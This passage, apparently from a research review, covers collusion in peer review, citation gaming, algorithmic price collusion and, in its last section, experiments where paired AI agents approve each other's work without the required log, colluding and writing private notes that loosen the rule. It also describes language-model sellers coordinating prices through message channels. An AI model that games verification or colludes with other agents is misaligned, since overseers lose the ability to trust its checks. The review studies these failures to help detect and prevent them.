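Li and colleagues matched their simulation of honest reviewing to public statistics from NeurIPS and ICLR. The simulation accepts 27% of papers and gives each reviewer an average of 4.3 reviews. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a second committee disagreed with the first on 23% of decisions, compared with 27% in the simulation. About half of the accepted papers changed in the real experiment, compared with 48% in the simulation. These similarities make the simulation's estimate of how many papers an ally's score would push over the cutoff more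 credible.

A conference's acceptance rate and level of disagreement don show how many rings exist, how large they are or how often allies get each other's papers. A conference with a few small rings could have the same acceptance rate and almost the same level of disagreement as one with none. Average scores don't show this either. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, 18 colluders raised the average by 0.13 points, but a slightly stronger set of submissions could do the same.

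The simulations are better at comparing rules, because the researchers can run the same conference twice and change only one thing. Random assignment's advantage over bidding follows from the formulas whatever the calibration, but the exact percentages depend on the chosen ring sizes, audit rates and values of g. Zhou and colleagues' reviewers also judged papers from titles and abstracts, with no discussion afterwards. At a real conference, an area chair might question a 7 from one reviewer when the others gave a 5, or might be friends with members of the ring.

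A conference could estimate g from its own records by counting how often reviewers receive a particular paper they bid on. The public figures for AAAI's 2026 conference don't give this rate. They show that more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. But a reviewer who bids on 40 papers and receives four of them would also count towards that figure, even though g is only 10% for that reviewer.

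## When a country or university gains by citing itself

A country's citation total can rise without anyone organising a ring. If a government ties promotion to citation counts, every researcher in the country has a reason to cite their own work a few extra times and perhaps to trade citations with colleagues. Small additions by thousands of authors raise the national total, even if no author intended that.

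### Italy's promotion thresholds

Under a university reform that Italy passed in 2010, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification. In the sciences and engineering, a government agency checks three numbers for each candidate: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The citation counts include self-citations. In 2012 the agency set its first thresholds at the medians for people who already held the post, so a candidate for full professor had to beat half of the current full professors on at least two of the three numbers before a committee would normally consider the application.

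Under this rule, candidates gain directly by citing themselves. Citing another Italian helps a candidate only if that person cites them in return, and otherwise it may help a competitor. So the rule rewards self-citation and citation trading, but not citing other Italians in general.

If everyone inflates their citation counts, the advantage largely disappears. Suppose the median is 200 citations and a candidate has 210. If the current professors all inflate their counts by 10%, the next median is 220, and a candidate who still has 210 fails. Researchers may therefore inflate their counts just to keep their place, as members of a citation ring do when everyone trades citations.

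### Measuring inwardness

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national totals. They defined a country's *inwardness* as the percentage of its citations that come from inside it:

$$I_c=\frac{S_c}{C_c}\times 100$$

Here C is the number of citations to country c's papers, and S is the number of those that are *country self-citations*. A citation is a country self-citation if the citing and cited papers share at least one country among their authors' affiliations. This includes authors citing themselves and Italians citing other Italians. If a purely French paper cites a Franco-Italian one, the citation counts as a self-citation for Italy as well as France.

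The comparison covered papers published from 2000 to 2016 by the G10, a group of eleven countries despite its name: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% to 30.73%, which took it from sixth place to second, behind the United States. Nearly all of the unusual growth came in the second half of the period:

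| | Rise 2000–2008, in percentage points | Rise 2008–2016, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| G10 average | 1.24 | 3.98 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the change added to Italy's total. If Italy's inwardness had risen by the G10 average after 2008, it would have reached 26.4% in 2016. A country with X citations from outside and inwardness I, written as a fraction, has X/(1 − I) citations in total. For the same X, going from 26.4% to 30.7% therefore means about 24% more citations from inside the country but only 6% more in total. That could lift Italy past a close competitor, but it couldn't explain a large rise in citations. On the Italian website ROARS, Baccini and colleagues called the recent sharp rise in Italy's citation impact "in essence, a mirage". That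 seems too strong unless the extra citations also attracted others from abroad.

Self-citations may attract citations from other people. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, cite an earlier estimate that each self-citation leads to one additional citation from others after a year and three after five years.

Italy's line began to diverge around 2010, before the thresholds existed. Baccini and colleagues explain that the data count a citation in the year the cited paper was published, so a 2013 article that cites a 2010 article raises the figure for 2010.

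### Other explanations for the rise

More international co-authorship would raise inwardness automatically, because citations from each partner country count as self-citations. But Italy's rate of international collaboration was among the lowest in Europe and didn't jump after 2009.

Italian researchers might instead have moved into narrower specialities, where they had fewer foreign papers to cite. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this but thought it implausible, because Italy had the largest rise of the eleven countries in 23 of 27 fields. The same result counts against the idea that Italian research shifted towards fields that cite more domestic work.

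However, the 23 fields include the social sciences and the arts and humanities, where the qualification relies on publications, not citations. If inwardness rose there too, the thresholds can't be the whole explanation. Baccini and colleagues warn that their database covers these fields poorly in Italy. Abramo and colleagues make the related objection that the national figures include company researchers and others with little interest in academic promotion.

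Baccini and colleagues argue that any increase must consist of normal citations or strategic ones, and that they have ruled out a large enough increase in normal citations to explain it. Their argument holds only if they have considered every innocent explanation. Abramo and colleagues suggest another, that authors who know their citations will be counted may take more care to credit their own relevant work.

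### What individual professors did

Abramo and colleagues studied 15,037 Italian professors in fields with citation thresholds. They counted a self-citation only when the same person had written both papers, so citations from co-authors and compatriots did not count. The average rose from 1.74 self-citations per paper in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After they allowed for factors such as how many of their own earlier papers professors could cite, the increase was 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers.

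The increase varied with what professors stood to gain:

| Position after the first qualification round | Increase in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified for the next rank | 4.2% |
| Associate professors who had qualified as full professors | 3.3% |

The first and last rows fit the incentive well. The full professors fit it less well, because they had no higher rank to seek. They still had to pass thresholds to sit on the committees, but their increase was more than twice that of the qualified assistant professors, who could still be promoted. The study also included no foreign professors for comparison, so it can't rule out a change that affected scientists everywhere.

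In a simpler comparison of 14,259 professors, without the statistical adjustments, 41.1% did not increase their rate and only 22 showed an extreme rise. If a typical author adds one reference in six papers, nobody can tell which reference it was, and the author may believe it belonged there. Additions this small could therefore inflate the national total even if an investigator found almost no one to accuse. The same could happen in a large population of AI agents.

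Self-citation of this kind is not collusion, but Italian researchers who cited one another might have been colluding tacitly. Inwardness can't show whether they were colluding or just using a colleague's work in the ordinary way, and the data on individual self-citations don't include citations between colleagues.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from a database of the world's most cited scientists. For most of the 2,303 Italians in its 2017 list, the ratio of self-citations to outside citations was similar to that of German, French and Japanese scientists. But 48 of the Italians, or 2.08%, cited themselves at least as often as others cited them. In the five other countries examined, the share ranged from 0.21% to 0.56%.

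This is weak evidence against an effect of the thresholds. Highly cited scientists are the least likely to need extra citations to pass, and D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves think the effect is probably concentrated among less cited researchers. They point out that Italy had 11.5% more scientists in the 2017 list than in a list based on whole careers, while the other five countries had fewer. They credit the evaluations with improving Italian research. Some of that improvement may be real, since Abramo and D'Angelo found in separate work that far fewer unproductive scholars won promotion after the reform.

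### The same pattern in other countries

The 2019 study had a flaw that affected every country. It counted all citations up to the time of the study, so papers from 2000 had many years to collect them and papers from 2016 had very few. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so they make up a larger share of the count for recent papers.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, corrected this by counting only citations from the year of publication and the year after. They measured self-citation in 50 countries using both the broad definition above and a narrower one that counted only authors who cited their own work from within the country. On both measures, the general rise disappeared, and most countries' rates fell over time. Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10 from 2010 onward.

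Twelve countries had unusual trends on both measures: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. All had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations. In Malaysia, a government plan to improve publications used a single indicator, the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations. The country's self-citation rate rose in the years that followed.

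Indonesia offers some evidence of actual rings. In 2017 its government launched an index that combines papers, citations and the h-index, and it uses the index for grants, promotions and salaries. Baccini and Petrovich cite a report that several top scorers had raised their scores by publishing in poor journals, citing themselves excessively or forming networks whose members cited each other.

Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also use citations to evaluate their universities, but their trends were normal. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that the difference depends on how directly citations affect a researcher's own job and pay. This is plausible, but they reconstructed the policies of the twelve countries after finding the unusual trends, and did not examine the other 38 in the same detail. They acknowledge that they can't offer a full causal explanation.

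China shows why a rise in domestic citations can be misleading. Between 1996 and 2018, its rate on the broad measure rose by 24.1 percentage points, while its authors' rate of citing themselves fell by 22 points. Over that period, Chinese researchers gained far more domestic work to cite. More of China's papers also had foreign co-authors, and citations from those co-authors' countries count as China's own.

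### Australia pays by the paper

Australia rewarded papers rather than citations, so universities could raise their totals with no endorsement beyond a journal's decision to publish. In 1995 the government added publication counts to the formula that divides research money among universities. The formula gave every refereed article the same weight, whichever journal it appeared in. Butler (2004) reports in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* that an article was worth about A$760 to a university in 1996 and A$3,300 in 2002. Butler adds in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

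Butler divided scientific journals into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, and measured the change in Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group:

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

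Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation, CSIRO, received no money under the formula, and their output shows no similar turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. The formula is therefore a likely cause of the extra papers.

The universities were competing for a fixed sum. If all of them had published 10% more, each paper would have earned about 9% less and every university would have received the same amount. A university that didn't publish more while the others did would have lost money. In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula because counting them seemed to have encouraged quantity at the expense of quality, but the universities' association argued for keeping them, and the government kept them.

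The effect on quality is more disputed. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reports that Australia's share of publications rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 wealthy countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. A formula that included publications only from 1995 is unlikely to have caused that fall, but Butler attributes the trends to a broader culture of evaluation.

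van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series. They concluded that Australian research had improved in quality as well as quantity, and that they could hardly find Butler's decline even when they reconstructed the original data. The argument continued over a comparison with Norway, whose funding formula takes some account of quality. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* rejects the conclusion that Norway's approach worked better, on the grounds that the comparison's own evidence contradicts it.

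An increase in papers in little-cited journals doesn't by itself show that good research suffered. If a country publishes 100 papers with an average of five citations and then adds 50 with an average of two, its average falls to four but its total citations rise from 500 to 600. Australian universities also published more in the most cited journals. Butler's evidence that funding changed the number of papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made research worse.

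### Universities that grow suddenly

A single university's research output can grow much faster than a country's, and for legitimate reasons. Queensland University of Technology went from 668 indexed papers in 1988–1992 to 2,554 in 1996–2000, and its share of papers in the least cited journals rose by 453%. It was one of several institutes of technology that had recently become universities and were building up their research. The formula gave these universities another reason to publish, and the two effects can't be separated using Butler's figures.

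Universities can also raise their citation totals by giving affiliations to highly cited outside researchers. Baccini and Petrovich describe Saudi universities doing this to improve their rankings. The practice can raise a university's score without anyone writing a new paper or adding a reference.

Lokman Meho, who helped analyse the *International Journal of Surgery*, introduced a Research Integrity Risk Index in 2025 after studying universities whose output had surged. Its first version combined a university's rate of retracted papers with the share of its papers in journals that citation databases had dropped. Both are signs of weak quality control, but neither shows whether the university's researchers traded citations. A high score could come from a scheme run by managers or from hundreds of authors who each chose a journal that accepts papers easily.

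## Learning algorithms that collude without communicating

Software can learn to collude by trial and error, without being instructed to or exchanging messages. Economists study this mainly in pricing, where they can record every move in a simulation and compare profits with what competition would produce. Two sellers who both keep their prices high resemble two authors who cite each other. Each seller gives up the customers it could win in the short run by undercutting the other, but both do better if both hold back.

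### Two sellers and a table of estimates

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Two simulated sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to supply. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, and customers buy from one of them or buy nothing. Seller 1's sales are

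$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The competitive price is 1.473, because if both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give a seller's profit per period at these two prices:

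| Seller's own price | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| 1.473 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

Each seller earns more by charging the lower price, whatever its rival does, yet both earn more if both charge the higher price than if both charge the lower one. As with traded endorsements, charging the higher price can be worthwhile only if the two are likely to deal with each other again.

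Each seller sets its price by *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It starts with no knowledge of the demand formula. It observes the two prices from the previous period and its own profit. With 15 prices to choose from, there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and for each pair the seller keeps 15 estimates, one for each price it could charge next. An estimate Q(s, a) stands for the total profit, with later profit discounted, from charging price a after seeing the pair s. After each period the seller updates only the estimate it has just used:

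$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the new pair of prices. The weight on the next period, δ, is 0.95, and α, which sets how fast new experience replaces old, is 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose the current estimate is 5.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best estimate for the new pair is 5.20. The updated estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. Sellers can learn restraint because the update includes the value of the new pair, so a price that earns less today can still gain a higher estimate if it leads to a pair that is profitable tomorrow.

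A seller that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never find out about the others. So it sometimes picks a price at random, with a probability that shrinks over time as

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}.$$

In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so each seller still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ends when neither seller's preferred response to any pair of prices has changed for 100,000 periods.

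Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the *profit gain*:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, or a profit of about 0.320 per period, 44% above the competitive level. When the researchers varied α and β, the average stayed between 70% and 90%. The coarse price grid explains little of this, because two sellers charging the available price just above the competitive one would have a profit gain of only about 12%.

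The profit gain was much lower in cases where theory predicts that collusion should fail. It fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and sellers with no memory of past prices did only slightly better than the grid alone would explain. The gain also fell with more competition, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that the sellers are colluding, since two bad learning algorithms might fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore stopped the sessions once behaviour had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let both sellers' learned strategies set prices again.

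If both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. Permanent punishment would not have lasted through the learning phase, when each seller often cut its price by accident.

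After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the forced price before their prices recovered. A punishment would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point would first move further away from it.

### Learning that takes years

With moderate settings, the sellers' behaviour took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before then, that firms could train their software in simulations first, and that better algorithms learn faster because they update many estimates at once.

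Den Boer and colleagues explain the delay by reducing the market to the two prices in the table above. A strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift* can sustain high prices there. A seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cheats, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. But this strategy is a best reply to itself only when sellers choose at random less than about 29% of the time, and in the team's simulation the rate took 12,308 periods to fall that low. Even then, sellers stuck at the low price must both try the high one in the same period, perhaps several times, to escape. The chance of both trying it in a given period was 2% at that point and below 0.01% by period 40,000.

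In 41% of 1,000 runs, both sellers ended up using win-stay, lose-shift. In about 53% of runs, the two strategies were not best replies to each other, although prices could still be high. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. It argues that firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange this.

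These points are strong evidence that firms won't collude by accident if they run this particular algorithm in a live market. They are weaker evidence against collusion by software in general. According to *Artificial Collusion* itself, someone could probably build an algorithm that learns to collude and performs well, but it would need much more sophisticated methods.

### Punishment or poor exploration

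Economists usually follow Joseph Harrington, who defines collusion as the use of a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for deviating. Several critics doubt that Q-learners have such a scheme. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suspect that the sellers explore too little to discover that lower prices would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning rule so that sellers also estimated what other prices would have earned in the same period, and prices became competitive. Den Boer and colleagues add that strategies without rewards or punishments can produce the same pattern after a forced price cut.

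*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they return permanently to low prices after a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that much broader families of pricing algorithms can also keep prices high without threats.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, switched learning off, and reproduced the original result. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival also lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the forced cut brought an immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208.

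Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs the rival cut its own price below its starting level, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this response. It makes little sense as punishment for cheating, because a seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival. It also weakens the argument from small price cuts, since the sellers seem to pass through low prices after almost any disturbance. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same long-run prices.

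The researchers also calculated each seller's most profitable deviation, given how its partner would react. This deviation could involve many price changes over many periods, and it raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions ended with each seller playing a best response along the usual path of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible because they read the earlier check as testing one deviation at a time, while theirs tests a whole plan of price changes.

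The 17.5% figure applies only to a partner that never adapts, and it fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour settled, as in the original experiment. Still, it suggests that prices stay high largely because neither seller tries profitable deviations. In a further test that supports this, the researchers paired each trained seller with a scripted rival that would charge a high price until someone undercut it and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

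Most of these pairs are not colluding under Tran and Yu's stricter condition, which requires that the reaction to a price cut make cheating unprofitable. They do react to a price cut, so a looser definition might still include them. Customers pay the same high prices either way, but the remedy differs. Better exploration would correct high prices that result from a mistake, but if a real threat sustains them, it might only help a seller confirm that the threat works.

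### Meeting a new rival

Firms that train their pricing software in advance will later meet rivals whose software trained separately. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired pricing algorithms from separate training runs, with learning switched off. The algorithms had earned 70–87% of the possible gain from collusion in training, but in the new pairs they averaged competitive profits, however long they played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an 80% fall in a similar index based on prices. The fall was just as large when the newly paired algorithms had learned to charge the same price, so their learned reactions to price changes failed to transfer.

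Calvano and colleagues had tried this while the algorithms were still learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Even that recovery would take tens of thousands of periods at real prices, which Eschenbaum and colleagues consider impractical for most firms.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to keep prices high after a change of rival, at least in some markets. They let each seller see only its own last price, which forced it to learn a simpler strategy. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish the rival for cutting it, so these high prices are not collusion by Harrington's definition. Firms could also bring about such prices without ever discussing them, by agreeing on what their algorithms may observe.

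### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software that its makers describe as using AI became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when stations adopted the software.

Nobody publishes a list of adopters, so the team looked for abrupt changes in markers of how each station set prices, such as how many times a day it changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors. A station counted as an adopter if at least two markers had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. Most of these breaks came in mid-2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

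Stations that adopt the software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can help stations pay for the software, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one station. This method would mislead if brands also changed their pricing policy in other ways when they backed the software.

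The estimates changed between an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), and the version that Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, summarised under the same title:

| | 2021 draft | 2023 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station in a small market adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

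The last row covers markets with two stations in the draft and two or three in the summary. In a notice for a talk by Ershov, the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gives that rise as 30%. In every version, margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, or in small markets where only some stations adopted the software. Better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at lone stations too, so the increase probably came from weaker competition.

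In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as they might if it needed time to learn. Adopters also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, while their response to price increases showed no comparable change. The team used response speed to identify adopters, so the method partly explains their faster reactions, but not the difference between cuts and increases. That difference fits a rule of matching price cuts better than it fits the Q-learners that lowered their prices after any disturbance.

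The study can't show what the software was doing. Several stations may have bought it from the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices. The team knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anti-competitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. So the petrol station study supports the claim that pricing software can weaken competition, but it doesn't confirm that this happens through the mechanism in the simulations.

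### Language models that set prices

A language model starts with knowledge of markets and can follow written instructions, so it doesn't need a million periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. According to *Sticky Collusion*, the models colluded, and harmless-looking phrases in their prompts changed how much they colluded. A firm could therefore raise its prices by rewording an instruction, without intending to collude or leaving any text about cooperating with a competitor.

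In *Sticky Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such collusion depends on the participants. It survived when the models differed in size but not when a language model faced a Q-learner. Adding sellers reduced it, though not steadily. Collina and colleagues (2025) found that one participant can break algorithmic collusion by playing a *no-regret* strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed choice would have. Such a seller would not keep charging a high price if a lower one would clearly have earned more.

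With language models, too, it is hard to tell a learned understanding from a habit. Before settling on a different task, *Sticky Collusion* used the prompts from Fish and colleagues in a two-seller market to test whether collusion lasted after circumstances changed. The trial was unusable because fresh agents had no competitive behaviour to return to, so continued high prices could have been due to inertia.

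Language models can also collude explicitly if they have a way to talk. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers in an eight-round auction with an optional message channel. Their prompts had an instruction to maximise profit but no mention of coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. Another language model scored the logs for illegality from 0 to 10. Across 13 models, the share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% to 75%.

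Those models date from 2025, and the scores are based on what the agents wrote, not on how far prices rose. In a variant where sellers could not message each other, some of the reported cases involve a seller and a buyer agreeing on a price, which is often just bargaining. The prompts also told each agent that another system handled risk checks, which may have made it less cautious. The experiment does show that a message channel can turn tacit collusion into explicit collusion, which leaves a record that an overseer can read.

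### From prices to endorsements

Agents in the pricing experiments did not judge each other's work, so applying these results to endorsements is an inference. The two settings share a repeated structure and a reward for mutual favours. Two AI agents that review each other's work in every round are playing the donation game, where b is the value of an acceptance and c is what the giver loses by granting it. An agent that remembers the last pair of verdicts and cares about later rounds could learn by trial and error that mutual acceptance leaves it better off.

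Win-stay, lose-shift would work here too. An agent would accept if both had given the same verdict last time and refuse otherwise. Cheating would bring b in one round and nothing in the next, after which both would accept again. Accepting in both rounds brings b − c each time. With weight d on the next round, accepting is at least as good when

$$(b-c)(1+d)\ \ge\ b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

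If b is 1 and c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.11, barely above the 0.10 needed when partners drop a cheat for good. The agents could therefore forgive accidental refusals without making the bargain much less stable.

The dispute about punishment also applies here. Checking work takes effort, so an agent may lose nothing, or even save effort, by accepting work unchecked. It might therefore accept everything, whatever its partner does, which would inflate scores without being collusion. To tell such an agent from a colluder, an experimenter could force its partner to refuse and watch the agent's next verdict. The experimenter could also force an unexpected acceptance and pair the agent with a stranger, as the audit of the Q-learners suggests.

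Three features of the pricing experiments do not carry over:

1. **A visible price.** Each seller sees exactly what its rival charged in the last period. An author usually doesn't know who wrote an anonymous review, and a citation may appear a year or more after the favour it repays. AI agents that receive each other's verdicts at once are closer to the sellers than most scientists are.
2. **A known competitive benchmark.** The profit gain can be calculated only because the demand formula gives the competitive and monopoly profits. No formula gives the number of citations that two honest authors would exchange, so a null model has to estimate it.
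3. **A market that clears.** Customers limit what a cartel can charge. When both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each loses 23% of its sales, and going higher would reduce their profit. Accept verdicts drive no customers away, so unless there is a quota or an outside check, two agents could approve everything.

The lack of a market also changes what outsiders can do. A seller's high price benefits all its rivals, so a third seller can undercut two that collude and take their customers. Agents can choose whom to endorse, so two of them can favour each other in a population of thousands, and an honest third agent can only withhold its own endorsement. More participants, or one that refuses to collude, may therefore do less to break up a ring than to break up a cartel.

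## AI agents that approve each other's work unchecked

The most direct experiments on approval between AI agents use a game in which two agents do separate tasks and then check each other's work. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built the game, and two later papers reuse it. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues train agents to stop approving work they haven't checked. In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Adrian Cahyono examines what keeps agents approving unchecked work once they have started.

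### The peer-verification game

The two agents, Alice and Bob, usually run on the same language model. They play a series of episodes with four steps each:

1. Each agent does its own task with software tools, such as testing whether a short program has a bug. A log records every use of a tool.
2. The agents exchange short messages.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each agent learns its reward and which verdicts were right, then writes a private reflection that stays in its memory.

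An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete, unsummarised log. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, five rounds of messages carry about 1,000 characters, while a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. A log of that length can't be sent in full, so the rule permits only rejection.

The reward does not depend on the log. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the other agent's work is correct, and another 10 if the other agent's verdict on its work is correct. In the prompt, each agent is told to maximise its total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the policy takes priority over the reward.

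Both papers call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the complete log.

### Why approval pays

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. An agent that hasn't seen the log expects 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting. Accepting pays more when

$$10p > 10(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Before training, Luo and colleagues' model solved 87% of its tasks, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. If agents solved only 60% of their tasks, accepting would be worth 6 points and rejecting 4. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more points they give up by following the rule.

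In the donation game, the giver loses by endorsing its partner unless the partner endorses it back. Here, each correct verdict earns points for both agents, so accepting adds an expected 7.4 points to the giver's reward and to the recipient's. The giver gains even if its partner always rejects, so accepting doesn't depend on trust, patience or the threat of punishment.

A designer might keep this kind of reward and add a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show why that is fragile. Let accepting earn 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, where λ is the extra penalty. Let rejecting earn −1 and 1 in the same two cases. The expected rewards are

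$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } 1-2p,$$

so rejecting pays more only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

| Share of tasks solved | Penalty λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

Competent agents rarely hand over bad work, so they would seldom incur a penalty that applies only to bad work. A designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the agents improved.

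The incentive alone doesn't predict how often a model will collude. Luo and colleagues took the public transcripts of ten models from the original study and scored them on ten sequences of tasks. The models solved between 82% and 91.5% of their tasks, so all of them stood to gain a lot by accepting. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved only 83.5% but colluded slightly more, in 85% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in just 14%.

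### What the agents write to themselves

Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. None of its agents accepted without the log in the first episode. By the sixth, every agent had done so at least once, and over ten episodes 65.0% of episodes were collusive.

The agents' private reflections show how this change happens. An agent rejects work, learns that it was correct, and writes a note that loosens the rule. One agent decided to accept matching answers "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit". In the original study's transcripts, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting work accepted in their next verdict 63.8% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

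These notes predict the next verdict but may not cause it, since an agent that is about to change its mind may just write that down. Cahyono deleted all the notes from agents that were already colluding and stopped the reward, and the three models tested still colluded in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes. Most pairs could therefore keep colluding without the notes, though the notes may help them start.

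If the agents were instead checking the work by reading each other's summaries, the percentages in *PROVE* suggest that this didn't help. In the version where logs couldn't get through, the untrained agents gave 200 verdicts, 26 of them on incorrect work. They accepted 21 of those 26 (81%) and 124 of the 174 correct pieces (71%). The gap is too small to show that they preferred bad work, but there is no sign that they could recognise it.

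### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

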